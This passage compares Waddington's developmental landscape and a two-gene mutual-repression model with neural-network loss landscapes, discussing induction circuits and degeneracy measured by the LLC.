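Biologists have a similar pair of accounts of how an embryo's cells become different types. In *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), Conrad Waddington drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down a slope that divides into valleys, each leading to a type of cell. A second drawing showed the surface from below, held in shape by ropes attached to pegs, which represented genes. Hoogland and colleagues also compare neural networks with biological development, and the title of their 2024 paper refers to a "developmental landscape".

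In biology the landscape can sometimes be derived from the network of genes. Suppose two genes suppress each other, with activity levels $x$ and $y$ that follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+y^2} - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{a}{1+x^2} - y,$$

where $a$ is how strongly each gene is switched on. When $a$ is below 2, the cell settles into a state where both genes are equally active. Above 2, that state becomes a saddle, and the cell moves into one of two valleys, each with one gene dominant. The suppression between the genes explains why the valley splits.

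Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, justify this picture for a broad class of gene networks. Using earlier theorems by Stephen Smale and others, mathematicians can construct a suitable landscape by changing how they measure distance, even though the equations above don't describe a ball rolling straight downhill on any surface. Rand and colleagues list every landscape in which a cell chooses between three types as at most two conditions vary. Many gene networks can share one of these landscapes.

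Melinda Fagan, a philosopher of biology, argues in *Waddington Redux* (2012) that explanations of cell development need both mathematical models of the landscape and experiments on real cells. The landscape shows which choices are available and in what order, but only experiments can identify the molecules responsible.

A position in Waddington's landscape is a state of the cell, and the gene network shapes the landscape. In a loss landscape, a position is a setting of the weights, and the architecture and data determine the shape. An induction circuit is a feature of certain weight settings, so its biological counterpart is a type of cell, and attention heads don't correspond to genes. A neural network acquires the circuit as it moves across the loss landscape during training, whereas the gene network produces the landscape that the cell moves across.

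The two kinds of landscape also differ in degeneracy. Rand and colleagues rely on theorems about systems whose valleys each have a single lowest point and curve upward from it in every direction, except at moments such as $a=2$ when the landscape is changing. Neural networks usually have whole surfaces of equally good weights, and the LLC measures this degeneracy. The biological theory is therefore a better model of how training leaves a saddle than of anything the LLC describes.
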